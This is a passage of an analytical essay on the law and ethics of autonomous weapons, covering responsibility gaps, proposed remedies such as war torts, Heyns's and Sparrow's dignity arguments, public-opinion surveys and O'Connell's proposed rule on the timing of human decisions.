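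The responsibility gap may be smaller in practice than it appears. War crimes trials mostly concern deliberate or reckless killings, and a court could still convict anyone who ordered a machine to kill civilians or prisoners. Without such orders, machines would kill unlawfully mainly by mistake, and soldiers already mostly go unpunished for honest mistakes. Still, an army that replaced soldiers with autonomous weapons would lose the chance to convict those who fire recklessly, and any extra care that soldiers take because they fear punishment.

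### What the proposed remedies would do

Heyns listed several possible remedies in 2013, and other writers have proposed more. They differ in what they could achieve:

| Remedy | When could it lead to a conviction? | Does it compensate the family? | Does it suppose human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting responsibility before deployment | Never by itself | Not by itself | No |
| Recording and mandatory review | Never by itself, but it may supply evidence | Not by itself | No |
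| Splitting responsibility | Never by itself | Yes, through civil courts | No |
| Punishing recklessness in fielding a weapon | If someone knew of the risk | No | Only over the decision to field it |
| Extending command responsibility to negligence | If a commander should have known of the risk | No | Yes |
| State responsibility and war torts | Never | Yes | No |

Arkin's responsibility advisor has operators accept responsibility before a mission by typing their names. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. This would partly meet Sparrow's demand, because the victim's family would know who answers for the death, and that person would have volunteered. A court could not convict a general of a war crime just for signing a form,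 but if the form listed the weapon's known errors, the general could hardly deny having known about them.

Heyns also suggested that armies fit recording devices and review the footage after every killing, whoever the victim was. Robots may have an advantage over soldiers here, because designers can make them leave a digital trail. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks lawyers have overlooked administrative accountability, which can include internal inquiries and discipline. A review could show the public what happened even if nobody was guilty. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats the lack of such an explanation as a separate gap from the lack of anyone to blame.

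But a drone that explodes on its target may destroy its recordings, and jamming may stop it from sending them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks nobody can verify what a drone saw on a jammed mission, though investigators of the attack in Zaporizhzhia found a computer and code. An army may also keep its findings secret. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility under international law and disclose none of it at home.

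Splitting responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and officers may match how people already think. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved. Courts could divide damages this way but not guilt, because if five people each make a small, innocent contribution to a death, none of them is a murderer.

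Crootof discusses Geoffrey Corn's idea of "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who bought the weapon could be prosecuted for failures that were objectively foreseeable when they had it reviewed. She objects that this, like extending command responsibility, would in effect make negligence a crime. Lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would then be a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. She also thinks it would be hard to justify such a rule for only one kind of weapon.

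Crootof may be too pessimistic. She notes that tribunals already apply something like gross negligence to commanders, and that the Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. A crime limited to recklessness, such as fielding a weapon after tests showed that it attacks people who surrender, would avoid most of her objections. But it would not cover the undershirt killing, because the tests revealed no such flaw. If everyone took proper care, closing the criminal gap would mean punishing someone who had done nothing wrong.

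Requiring human control over an autonomous weapon would not guarantee that someone is guilty when it kills unlawfully. Crootof points out that an operator could make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and it could still kill unlawfully. The operator would not be guilty, even though we would know who was in control.

### Making the state pay

The state that fielded the drone is easier to hold responsible, because a claim against it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. States must already make reparation for serious violations of international humanitarian law by their forces, and Heyns thought autonomous weapons might call for more emphasis on this duty. Crootof wants states to recognise such violations as "war torts", after tort law, the part of civil law under which people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. An act could be both a war crime and a war tort.

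Crootof proposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which the state would pay victims even if nobody had been careless. Victims would otherwise have to prove fault in building or using software that even its designers may not understand. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less often, because under a negligence rule a state that took the standard precautions would owe nothing, no matter how often it used them.

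The settlement over the Iranian airliner shows how this might work. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, but never admitted fault. Crootof suspects that states object more to moral blame than to paying compensation, so they might accept responsibility more readily if it did not imply a crime.

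The International Court of Justice can hear one state's case against another over an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted that jurisdiction in general, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. She suggests a special tribunal where independent lawyers could sue on behalf of victims. That would help families who cannot afford a case, but the states that use these weapons would have to agree to it.

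Compensation cannot do everything that punishment does. Human Rights Watch argues that punishment deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. Compensation might not deter a rich state, which could treat payments to families as a running cost of its drones.

On the other hand, war torts could also help people whom criminal law does not cover. In a later article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable under international law for unintended harm from lawful attacks. If the drone had lawfully destroyed an ammunition truck and killed a passing farmer, his family would have no international claim. She therefore proposes a scheme that goes beyond autonomous weapons.

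### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

No court appears to have tried anyone yet for a killing by an autonomous weapon, but the deaths of three people at a petrol station in July 2026 have made the question more pressing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. He thinks commanders are unlikely to face prosecution when a weapon kills unforeseeably and out of sight, and he wants enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. The experts' draft covers human control before and during an attack, but he notes that once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch can count as human control.

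The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific petrol station, so the Zaporizhzhia strike probably does not leave a true responsibility gap. A prosecutor could ask whether the station was a lawful target and whether sending a drone that nobody could call off was reckless.

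A prosecutor would find no such decision in the undershirt killing, so prevention may matter more in that case than finding someone to blame. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, an army could still send drones to look for tanks, but it could not have used one that selected the soldier with the tent pole as a target.

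## Heyns's argument that machines should not decide who dies

Suppose the enemy soldier in the undershirt case had not surrendered and was carrying a rifle, and the drone identified him correctly and killed him without hurting anyone else. A human sniper could lawfully have shot him, so there would be no crime to investigate. Arkin would not object, but Heyns still would, because no human decided to kill the soldier.

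Heyns divides the debate into two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can choose targets at least as lawfully as people do. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines ought to have the power of life and death over people at all. He calls an objection pragmatic if better engineering or new rules on accountability could remove it. Neither would remove his own objection, which is that machines should not have this power. Perfect test results would show that a weapon hits the right people, but not whether a machine should have been choosing them. His objection also covers enemy fighters, whom the law allows an army to kill, while the worry about accuracy mostly concerns people whom the law protects.

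Heyns compares an autonomous weapon to a computer acting as a judge. He thinks we would refuse to let the computer sentence anyone to prison or death, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human judge's. Many readers will share that reaction, but a soldier in combat never gets the hearing that a defendant gets, even when the attacker is human. Heyns concedes that war differs from a trial because soldiers are responding to an emergency.

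### Why a human has to make the decision

His 2013 report and his 2017 article together give roughly this argument:

1. Killing someone is justifiable only if a human has considered whether it is necessary and accepts the moral cost of doing it.
2. A machine can do neither, because it does not understand what a life is worth and has no life of its own to lose.
3. The people who program or launch a fully autonomous weapon do not do it either, because they don't know whom the weapon will kill or in what circumstances.
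4. So when such a weapon kills, nobody has done what could justify the killing, even if the victim was a lawful target.

Heyns links the argument to the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing. He considers a killing arbitrary, whatever its result, if no human has thought about it. He rejects the objection that computers are less arbitrary than people because they treat like cases alike. He argues that no two situations in war are quite alike, and that consistency is not good in itself, since genocide is also consistent.

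Most of the dispute is about step 3, since somebody always decides to switch the weapon on. Heyns compares that person to a legislature that makes the death penalty mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights bodies widely regard such laws as violations of the right to life, because a judge must consider the particular case before deciding that no lesser sentence is adequate. A programmer who writes a targeting rule has likewise decided in advance, and in the abstract, that a certain kind of person will die.

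Heyns's own account of the law exposes a weakness in his comparison with the mandatory death penalty. In war, commanders may attack people simply for belonging to a category, such as the enemy's armed forces. An officer who orders an attack on a barracks has also decided in the abstract that a certain kind of person will die. The laws of war already permit much of what makes that penalty objectionable, so Heyns needs a further reason to think that a machine makes it worse.

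One of Heyns's reasons is that a human must "internalize" the cost of each life lost, which means roughly that somebody has it on their conscience. He thinks this has restrained war over generations. The leaders who made the central military decisions of the two world wars went on to found the United Nations, and parents who have known war pass on what they learned. If machines did the killing, he expects people would have less reason to prevent the next war. This is possible, but hard to test. Nuclear weapons may explain the absence of another world war at least as well, and the politicians who start wars have rarely done the killing themselves.

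### Dignity, hope and mercy

Heyns's other reason is the dignity of the person who dies. He holds that human rights protect a "dignified life", not just biological survival, and that dignity requires others to treat each of us as a separate and irreplaceable individual. A fully autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a profile and fires if they match. In Heyns's view, this reduces the target to an object to be destroyed, and does so even more to bystanders killed along with the target.

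The victim also has nobody to plead with. Heyns admits that most people under attack in modern war have no real chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity, but he thinks the slim possibility matters because people live partly on hope. He also thinks that merely knowing a machine might kill you affects your dignity while you are alive. He extends the argument to the attacking side, where citizens whose army kills by algorithm in their name lose the chance to make a moral choice and answer for it.

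At present, the law must permit a killing in war and a human must also be willing to do it, which leaves room for mercy. Soldiers sometimes judge an attack to be "lawful" but "awful" and let the enemy go. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a high decoration, but he escorted it to safety.

Arkin compares how often soldiers and machines break the rules, so his comparison leaves out mercy of this kind. Suppose soldiers spare five in every hundred enemy fighters they could lawfully kill. A machine that always fires when the law allows would kill those five as well, without breaking the law. Heyns's point therefore holds even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths, provided they count fighters' deaths too.

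Engineers could program a drone to leave crippled bombers alone, or to capture soldiers where it can, and it might then spare more people than most pilots would. But Heyns expects the arms market to favour weapons that use all the force the law allows, which seems likely. Even a restrained machine would spare people only in situations that somebody had anticipated, so it could not do what Stigler did and make an exception for the people in front of it. But it also would not treat people more harshly than its rules allowed, as the survey from Iraq suggests soldiers do.

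### Asaro's claim that the law already requires a human decision

Both of Heyns's texts draw on Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) also separates an empirical question from a moral one, and argues that the laws of war already contain an answer to the second. No treaty explicitly requires a human to make the decision to kill, but Asaro thinks the requirement is implicit in the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

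Asaro's main example is direct participation in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is intended to help one side at the other's expense. To apply these tests, an attacker has to interpret the act's military significance and what the person meant by it. Asaro infers that combatants have a legal duty to deliberate, not just to calculate the right answer. If so, a machine that always reached the right answer would still not do what the law requires, because it would not have deliberated.

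Heyns also argues that people cannot delegate a power they don't have. They have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot give a machine that authority. He cites the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires combatants to be commanded by a person, and the "principles of humanity" in the Martens Clause.

All this probably does not amount to an existing prohibition. The drafters' assumption that humans would decide is weaker than a rule that they must. An officer who launches a drone also commands it in the ordinary sense, and could deliberate as required before launch. Asaro tries to rule this out by demanding a considered human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force". But he acknowledges that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defence systems are precursors of autonomous weapons. If the law had always contained his rule, armies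 would have been breaking it for decades with hardly anyone objecting on that ground. His argument better supports a new treaty, which is what he wants.

Heyns's version is less demanding than Asaro's. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily about every shot.

### How Heyns's position changed between 2013 and 2017

In 2013 Heyns asked every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots until there was an international agreement on them. He asked, largely as an open question, whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it was, he wrote, this was an "overriding consideration", and no level of technical competence could justify using the robots.

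By 2017, Heyns thought the debate had advanced far enough for a firmer view. He rejected fully autonomous weapons permanently, even if they outperformed soldiers. But he defined "full autonomy" as the absence of meaningful human control, so he could accept a weapon that selected and attacked targets by itself if humans remained the real decision-makers. He saw no special objection to such weapons and thought armies might even have a duty to use them.

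Heyns gives the example of an enemy commander in a building with several civilians. The law might allow an air strike that kills everyone inside. A small autonomous weapon that could enter, find the commander and attack only him would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, because a human has named the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch. He would still consider banning such a weapon if armies were likely to misuse it elsewhere.

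The later position is stricter about some weapons and more permissive about others. It is also easier to defend, because Heyns no longer has to say that a machine's involvement in choosing a target is wrong in itself. But his conclusion now depends heavily on how much human control is enough.

### Shells, mines and soldiers who hate

One objection is that armies already kill without thinking about individuals. A gun crew that shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Heyns replies that landmines were banned partly because no human makes the decision to kill. That may be so, but the main reason was that mines go on killing civilians long after a war, and no comparable movement wants to ban artillery.

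Heyns could reply that the gun crew has decided to attack this trench now, and the shells land within a minute or so. This is a good reply, but it also applies to many autonomous weapons. An officer who sends a drone to attack whoever is in the same trench during the next five minutes has thought about the attack about as much as the gun crew has. The objection that a human already deliberated at deployment therefore succeeds against a ban on all autonomous weapons. It is much weaker for a drone that spends a day searching a province, because the officer who launched it could not have considered most of the situations it would meet. Heyns's later position can accommodate both cases.

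Another objection is that being killed by a soldier who hates you is no more dignified than being killed by a machine. Heyns grants that some humans have no sense of what a life is worth, but says that machines can never have one. His reply shows only that a human killer might respect his victim. In the Iraq survey, fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that even noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. If dignity depends on the killer's actual attitude, many human killings violate it too. If the capacity for respect is enough, a killer who doesn't use it seems to do the victim no good by having it, apart from the small chance of mercy.

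Critics also complain that dignity is too vague to support a ban. Heyns himself says the right to dignity is less clearly defined than the right to life. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects it explicitly, but the main UN treaty on civil and political rights mentions it only in passing, and the European Convention does not list it as a right. The law does use the idea elsewhere, for instance to protect the bodies of the dead. The larger problem is that Heyns uses the word for several different complaints, including the victim's treatment as an object, the loss of hope and the attacker's loss of moral agency. The demand that somebody consider whether a killing is necessary is clearer than any of these, and one can defend it without mentioning dignity.

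### Sparrow's weaker argument for a ban

Robert Sparrow, whose earlier article asked who could be blamed for a robot's war crime, helped Asaro found a group in 2009 that called for talks on prohibiting these weapons. But in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) finds the foundations of the argument from dignity weaker than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed. He thinks they can still support a ban.

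Heyns first concedes to Arkin that autonomous weapons might tell military from civilian targets more reliably than people do in some settings, such as combat between aircraft or attacks on tanks and warships in a defined area. If using the weapons is wrong even in those settings, the reason must be something other than unreliable targeting.

Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Heyns also cites. Nagel argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier can do this while trying to kill an enemy. He recognises the enemy as a combatant and would hold his fire if the man were a civilian, so he acknowledges him as someone with claims against him. If a robot chooses the victim, this relationship seems to be missing, since nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

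But this argument assumes that the robot does the killing. Sparrow thinks that a robot without moral agency is better understood as a tool, so the killer is the officer who launches it. There is then a relationship between the officer and the people killed, even though the officer doesn't know who they will be. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know that either. Sparrow accepts that calling these machines tools becomes less convincing as they make more complex decisions, but he expects at least some of the weapons now in development to have no agency at all.

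Sparrow therefore considers what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy is a war crime, even though it causes no suffering, because it shows contempt for the person. Convention partly determines which acts count as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is still real. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people also expresses profound disrespect, because most people understand it as treating the victims like vermin. Defenders of the weapons point out that a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter could fire the same missile and kill the victim in the same way. Sparrow answers that the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just its missile, so choosing a robot can be disrespectful even if the wound is identical.

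This version avoids the trouble with hateful soldiers, since it doesn't depend on what the killer feels. It also explains why people might object to robots but not to artillery. But if the wrong lies in what an act expresses, and a society's shared understanding determines what it expresses, then the wrong could disappear as people get used to the weapons. Sparrow says a successful ban would recognise something already true of them, as he thinks happened with chemical weapons. That is hard to reconcile with an argument from convention. At the least, his argument requires that most people regard these weapons as disrespectful.

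### What surveys show about public conscience

Heyns's argument also depends on public attitudes, because he thinks the law must take account of people's strong intuitions about "killer robots", and the Martens Clause refers to the dictates of public conscience. Sparrow relied on a poll that found high levels of hostility to such weapons. Even in the survey by Arkin's laboratory, a majority rejected autonomous robots that kill people.

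*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a much larger study, gives a more complicated picture. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, respondents rated how far they agreed with statements of principle and how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. The table shows average answers.

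| Country | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Agree that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | Find the autonomous defence system appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
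| Italy | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

The first two columns support Heyns and Sparrow. People in every country agreed with the principle, mostly by a wide margin, and the autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses everywhere. But the average respondent found it more inappropriate than appropriate only in Britain. Many people evidently believe that machines must never make life-and-death decisions, yet tolerate a system that seems to make them.

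The question's wording may explain part of this. It described a defensive system, and "enemy units" could mean tanks or drones, which Heyns's argument does not cover. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would have mattered more if the question had described an offensive weapon. The averages may also slightly overstate how favourably people view the system, because those with stronger principled objections were more likely to say that they could not assess any of the six uses. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any.

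People's principles affected their answers, but less than their general attitudes to technology did. On the seven-point scale, people whose opposition to lethal autonomy was one standard deviation above average rated the defence system about 0.17 points lower, other things being equal. People whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation above average rated it 0.74 points higher. If support does follow people's everyday opinion of AI, it could change for reasons unrelated to war.

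Jungherr and colleagues also cite Horowitz and Maxey, who found earlier that some people oppose autonomous weapons out of moral conviction, while others would change their minds if the weapons worked well. Only the first group clearly agrees with Heyns. A court using these figures to judge the public conscience could fairly conclude that people want humans to control lethal force, but not that people everywhere condemn every weapon that attacks on its own. The nine countries did not include Ukraine, where people have the most recent experience of such weapons.

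### Twenty more civilian deaths

Suppose an army will carry out a series of attacks whatever happens. If humans direct them, 100 civilians will die. If fully autonomous weapons carry them out, 80 will die, and the military result will be the same. Heyns's principle implies that the army should use humans, even though 20 more civilians will die.

He can't say that those 20 would at least die with their dignity intact. The attackers would have either failed to recognise them or accepted them as collateral damage, so probably nobody would have thought about any of them as individuals.

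Heyns himself asks whether human rights lawyers should really give up life-saving technology for the sake of "vague considerations such as dignity". He replies that we do not always choose the option that saves the most lives. For example, we forbid torture even when it might reveal a bomb, and we limit mass surveillance even when it might expose a terrorist plot. He also denies that the case is a choice between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity. There may be nobody to hold accountable for the deaths of the 80 civilians the machines kill, the fighters die without anyone having deliberated about killing them, and the people in whose name the weapons kill lose something too.

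The comparison with torture is less helpful than it looks. A ban on torture protects the prisoner from a terrible harm, but under a ban on autonomous weapons most of the enemy fighters would still be killed, by people instead of machines. They would gain a human decision and a small chance of mercy, and 20 other people would die as a result. Surveillance is also different, because the public that enjoys the privacy also runs the risk. With autonomous weapons, the civilians at risk live in the war zone, and the ban partly protects the dignity of the army that is attacking them.

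Heyns mentions a closer parallel elsewhere in the article. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. Such an order could have saved people on the ground, and the passengers might well have died anyway, but the court held that it would violate the passengers' dignity. So at least one legal system sometimes puts dignity above the number of survivors. However, the passengers in such a case are innocent, whereas most of the people autonomous weapons are meant to kill are lawful targets.

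Sparrow questions whether we should be comparing 100 deaths with 80 at all. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers kill three. We owe it to each civilian not to attack them, and he thinks a lower total is decisive only for someone who judges actions purely by their consequences. He is right about deliberate and negligent killing. But if the army has taken proper care in both cases and the remaining deaths are honest mistakes, people can prefer fewer deaths without judging actions purely by their consequences.

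One might also ask which kind of attack the civilians would prefer. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to far more destructive operations by the Pakistani army. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attackers have left people only a choice between two threats. Such consent would not justify attacking them. But if the attack will happen anyway, a villager who doesn't know whether he would be among the 20 has a strong reason to prefer the machines. Heyns would be overruling that preference for the sake of human dignity.

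It is unclear whether Heyns would still object if the machines killed far fewer civilians than humans do. In 2013 he called the objection overriding, which suggests that he would refuse the machines even if they killed one civilian where humans would kill 100. In 2017 he described the choice as a judgement about all the advantages and disadvantages, which suggests that he would accept the machines if they saved enough lives, although he also compared the ban to the one on torture. The 2017 position is more plausible, but it replaces an absolute prohibition with a strong presumption against the machines.

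Heyns has two better ways to defend the presumption. He could look beyond a single series of attacks, since the weapons would save no lives overall if they also made wars a quarter more common. He could also point out that he accepts autonomous weapons under human control. If machines with humans in control would kill 85 civilians, the principle would lead to five more deaths than full autonomy, instead of 20 more. The difference would be largest where the machine's advantage is speed, because a person needs time to consider an attack. Where the advantage is better sensors, the machine would save as many lives with a human in charge.

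## O'Connell's rule that a human must decide near the time of killing

Heyns asks for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell also specifies when, proposing a treaty that would require a human to make the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". The chapter describes the law as it stood in mid-2013, shortly after Heyns's report to the UN.

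### From necessity to conscience

Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Killing is lawful only when it is necessary, in war as well as in peace.
2. Necessity depends on the circumstances, and an attacker has to judge it before the rules on distinction and proportionality become relevant.
3. Even someone with a legal right to kill must make a moral judgement about whether to do it.
4. That judgement needs a conscience, and it must come from someone whom others can hold to account.
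5. So a human has to make it, at or very near the moment of impact.

The first step comes from Augustine and Aquinas, who treated peace as the normal state and violence as justified only to restore it. The second is that a killing must be necessary. Suppose an army has held a town for months, and an insurgent commander is asleep in a house that a patrol could easily reach. A drone might identify him correctly and kill nobody else, which would satisfy distinction and proportionality, but O'Connell would first ask whether anyone needed to kill him. She relies on the Red Cross's guidance on direct participation in hostilities, under which necessity is expected to restrain soldiers most where they control the area and are going after selected individuals, much as police do. In a large battle between organised armies, necessity adds little to the other rules.

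Military lawyers dispute this. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) argue that military necessity is a principle behind the whole law of war rather than a separate rule, and that this law already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. They note that this part of the guidance was very controversial, because its critics think an enemy who wants to live can surrender. If the critics are right, the army may kill the sleeping commander, and O'Connell's first two steps lose much of their legal force in wartime. The third would still hold as a moral claim, since a soldier who may lawfully kill has to decide whether to do so.

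O'Connell concedes to Arkin that computers may learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do now. People once thought that a computer could never make the subjective decisions needed to beat a human at chess, and she expects they may be wrong about legal judgment too. But she would not change her mind even if Arkin's robots applied the law perfectly, because conscience, common sense and intuition seem to her impossible to program. She adds that in rare cases conscience may even require someone to defy the law.

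O'Connell goes further and says that even a computer that replicated the human conscience should not make the decision to kill, because nobody could hold it accountable. Her case against such a computer rests on accountability alone. A human who approves each target can at least explain the choice, so her rule would narrow the responsibility gap but not close it.

### Time as the test

Remotely piloted drones already put the person who kills thousands of miles from the target. In her abstract, O'Connell warns that a fully autonomous weapon can also separate the person from the killing in time, because someone may have programmed its computer years before it kills. The table applies her rule to several weapons, using approximate times.

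| Weapon | Last human decision | Time until impact | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | A soldier fires at a person | About a second | Yes |
| Missile from a remotely piloted drone | The crew fires at a target on their screen | Usually under a minute | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile | Leaders order the launch | About half an hour, with no way to abort | Doubtful |
| Landmine | A soldier lays it | Minutes to decades | No |
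| Drone that searches for targets | An officer launches it | Minutes to days | Depends on when the clock starts |

The rule must depend on when a human chooses the target, not on how old the software is, because a homing missile may also run on code that is years old. A pilot who fires that missile has just decided which aircraft to attack. An officer who launches a searching drone has decided only where it will look, and months-old software determines whom it kills there.

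O'Connell's rule can be read in two ways. She says that the time between "the deployment of force and the lethal impact" should be short, which suggests that it is measured from launch. A drone that found its victim within two minutes would then satisfy the rule. But she also wants a human to make the decision to kill. If that means a decision about the particular target, the drone breaks the rule however fast it is, because no human decided to kill that target.

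O'Connell wants a person's conscience to bear on the killing, so that person must know something about who is there as well as decide shortly beforehand. The reported Ukrainian attack on Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 shows why a recent decision is not enough. Sari, in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, describes the attack as a one-off test. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the drones struck within minutes, the attack could satisfy a rule that only limits the time from launch, even though by his account nobody had considered the people in the field individually.

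### How near is near enough?

O'Connell sets no specific time limit and leaves the details to negotiators. She suggests that the time required might depend on the target, with "more for a single enemy combatant, less for a squadron of attack drones". This is ambiguous, but she probably means that a human should have longer to think before killing a person than before shooting down a machine, since it would be odd to allow a longer gap between decision and death when the target is a person. If so, the rule needs a minimum time for deliberation as well as a maximum gap between the decision and the killing, so that the human has time to think but still decides late enough to know the current situation.

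The maximum delay between the human's decision and the killing would need to vary by place. Suppose civilians enter a target area at random, on average once every two hours on a village street and once every ten days on a remote stretch of sea. If T is the average gap between arrivals, the chance that at least one civilian arrives within time t after the decision is 1 − e^(−t/T).

| Time since the decision | Village street | Remote sea |
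|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 0.2% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 2.5% |

A six-hour-old decision at sea is safer than a half-hour-old decision in the village. A time limit strict enough for the village would forbid many attacks at sea that endanger hardly anyone, and one designed for the sea would be useless in the village. Negotiators could set different limits for different settings, but they would then be regulating according to how quickly a situation can change, using time as a proxy.

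### Weapons that armies already use

A strict time rule would also forbid some weapons that states have long accepted. O'Connell welcomes this for landmines, because she thinks a ban on autonomous killing could strengthen the landmine ban and might lead states that never joined the landmine treaty to consider themselves bound. But anti-tank mines and sea mines also fail her test, and the law has regulated sea mines since 1907 without banning them altogether.

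Intercontinental missiles pose a different problem because a human decides to launch one, but apparently nobody can stop it afterwards. O'Connell suggests that states might have to refit these missiles so that a person could abort the strike before impact. The ability to abort would be valuable if leaders had launched because of a false alarm, but states would worry that an enemy might learn how to send the abort signal.

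If the power to abort is enough, as she suggests, the last decision to attack need not come near impact. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which would take about four hours to fly that far at the speed of an airliner. An abort link would bring it within the rule. By the same reasoning, a drone could search for a day and still comply if its radio link worked and somebody was watching, but it would stop complying as soon as the enemy jammed the link.

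O'Connell's rule concerns offensive force, and she would arguably allow more automation in defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which Israel uses to shoot down incoming rockets. Even these systems should operate only on the state's own territory or on the high seas.

This exception seems too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. Taken literally, it would not cover an American Patriot battery that protects an ally's city from missiles, because the battery is on foreign soil. But it might cover a sentry gun that shoots people who cross a border, since the gun is defensive and on the state's own territory. An exception for systems in any location that shoot down incoming weapons, and only for those systems, would make more sense.

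### Is it enough to decide at launch?

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College when they wrote, argue that humans are "never really 'out of the loop'". They agree that machines are unlikely to make the law's subjective judgements for the foreseeable future. But people can make those judgements earlier, when they program the weapon, adjust its settings and decide to send it into a particular area. The decisive moment is the commander's order, and a court can ask whether that order was reasonable, given what the weapon could recognise, how fast conditions were changing and how much doubt the settings allowed.

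O'Connell replies that Schmitt and Thurnher admit human input could come long before the killing but fail to deal with what follows from this. She says most people would agree that someone who programs a computer months or years ahead is no longer meaningfully involved. In her view, Schmitt and Thurnher assert without evidence that the present system of accountability will keep working.

The reply is partly unfair, because they call time "a particularly critical issue" in their published article. They write that the longer ago a human last programmed the weapon, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it. For example, a commander may have set the weapon's limits after studying when local people go to work and to market, and those habits may have changed since.

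Both sides think delay counts against an attack, and they would often reach the same verdict. They disagree about cases where the delay does no harm. Suppose a navy sends an armed robot submarine to spend a week searching a closed military zone for enemy submarines, and the commander correctly expects no other vessels there. Schmitt and Thurnher could call the order reasonable. O'Connell would object that no human decided to kill the enemy crew near the time they died.

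O'Connell's rule also has military disadvantages. Schmitt and Thurnher expect some future battles to move too fast for human operators, and note that an enemy can jam the links that keep people involved. They also argue that a ban could endanger civilians. Under the duty to take precautions, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if an available human-controlled one would do the same job with less civilian harm and no significant extra risk to its operator. If the autonomous weapon were safer for civilians, a ban would rule it out and leave the commander free to use the more harmful one. This is a serious problem for O'Connell because she concedes that machines may come to apply the law as well as the lawyers do.

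### A treaty or gradual norms

O'Connell expects that autonomous weapons will eventually be easy for states to get, so she wants a treaty before they are widespread. Her main precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such lasers in war. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that states gave up very little with that ban, because lasers that dazzle people temporarily can generally do the same job, and that autonomous weapons promise much larger advantages.

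She also applies the political scientist Ann Florini's account of how new norms succeed. A norm needs a prominent promoter, a fit with existing norms, and favourable conditions. O'Connell thought in 2013 that a ban fitted existing law well but that conditions were poor, since states were buying drones and manufacturers wanted the contracts. Still, she thought negotiations could help create customary law even if they produced no treaty.

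Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expect a ban to fail because autonomy will arrive in small steps. They imagine a robot scout that at first only points out an enemy weapon to a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. A later version asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. States would struggle to agree on which version a treaty should prohibit, and the states most interested in the weapons would be the least likely to join.

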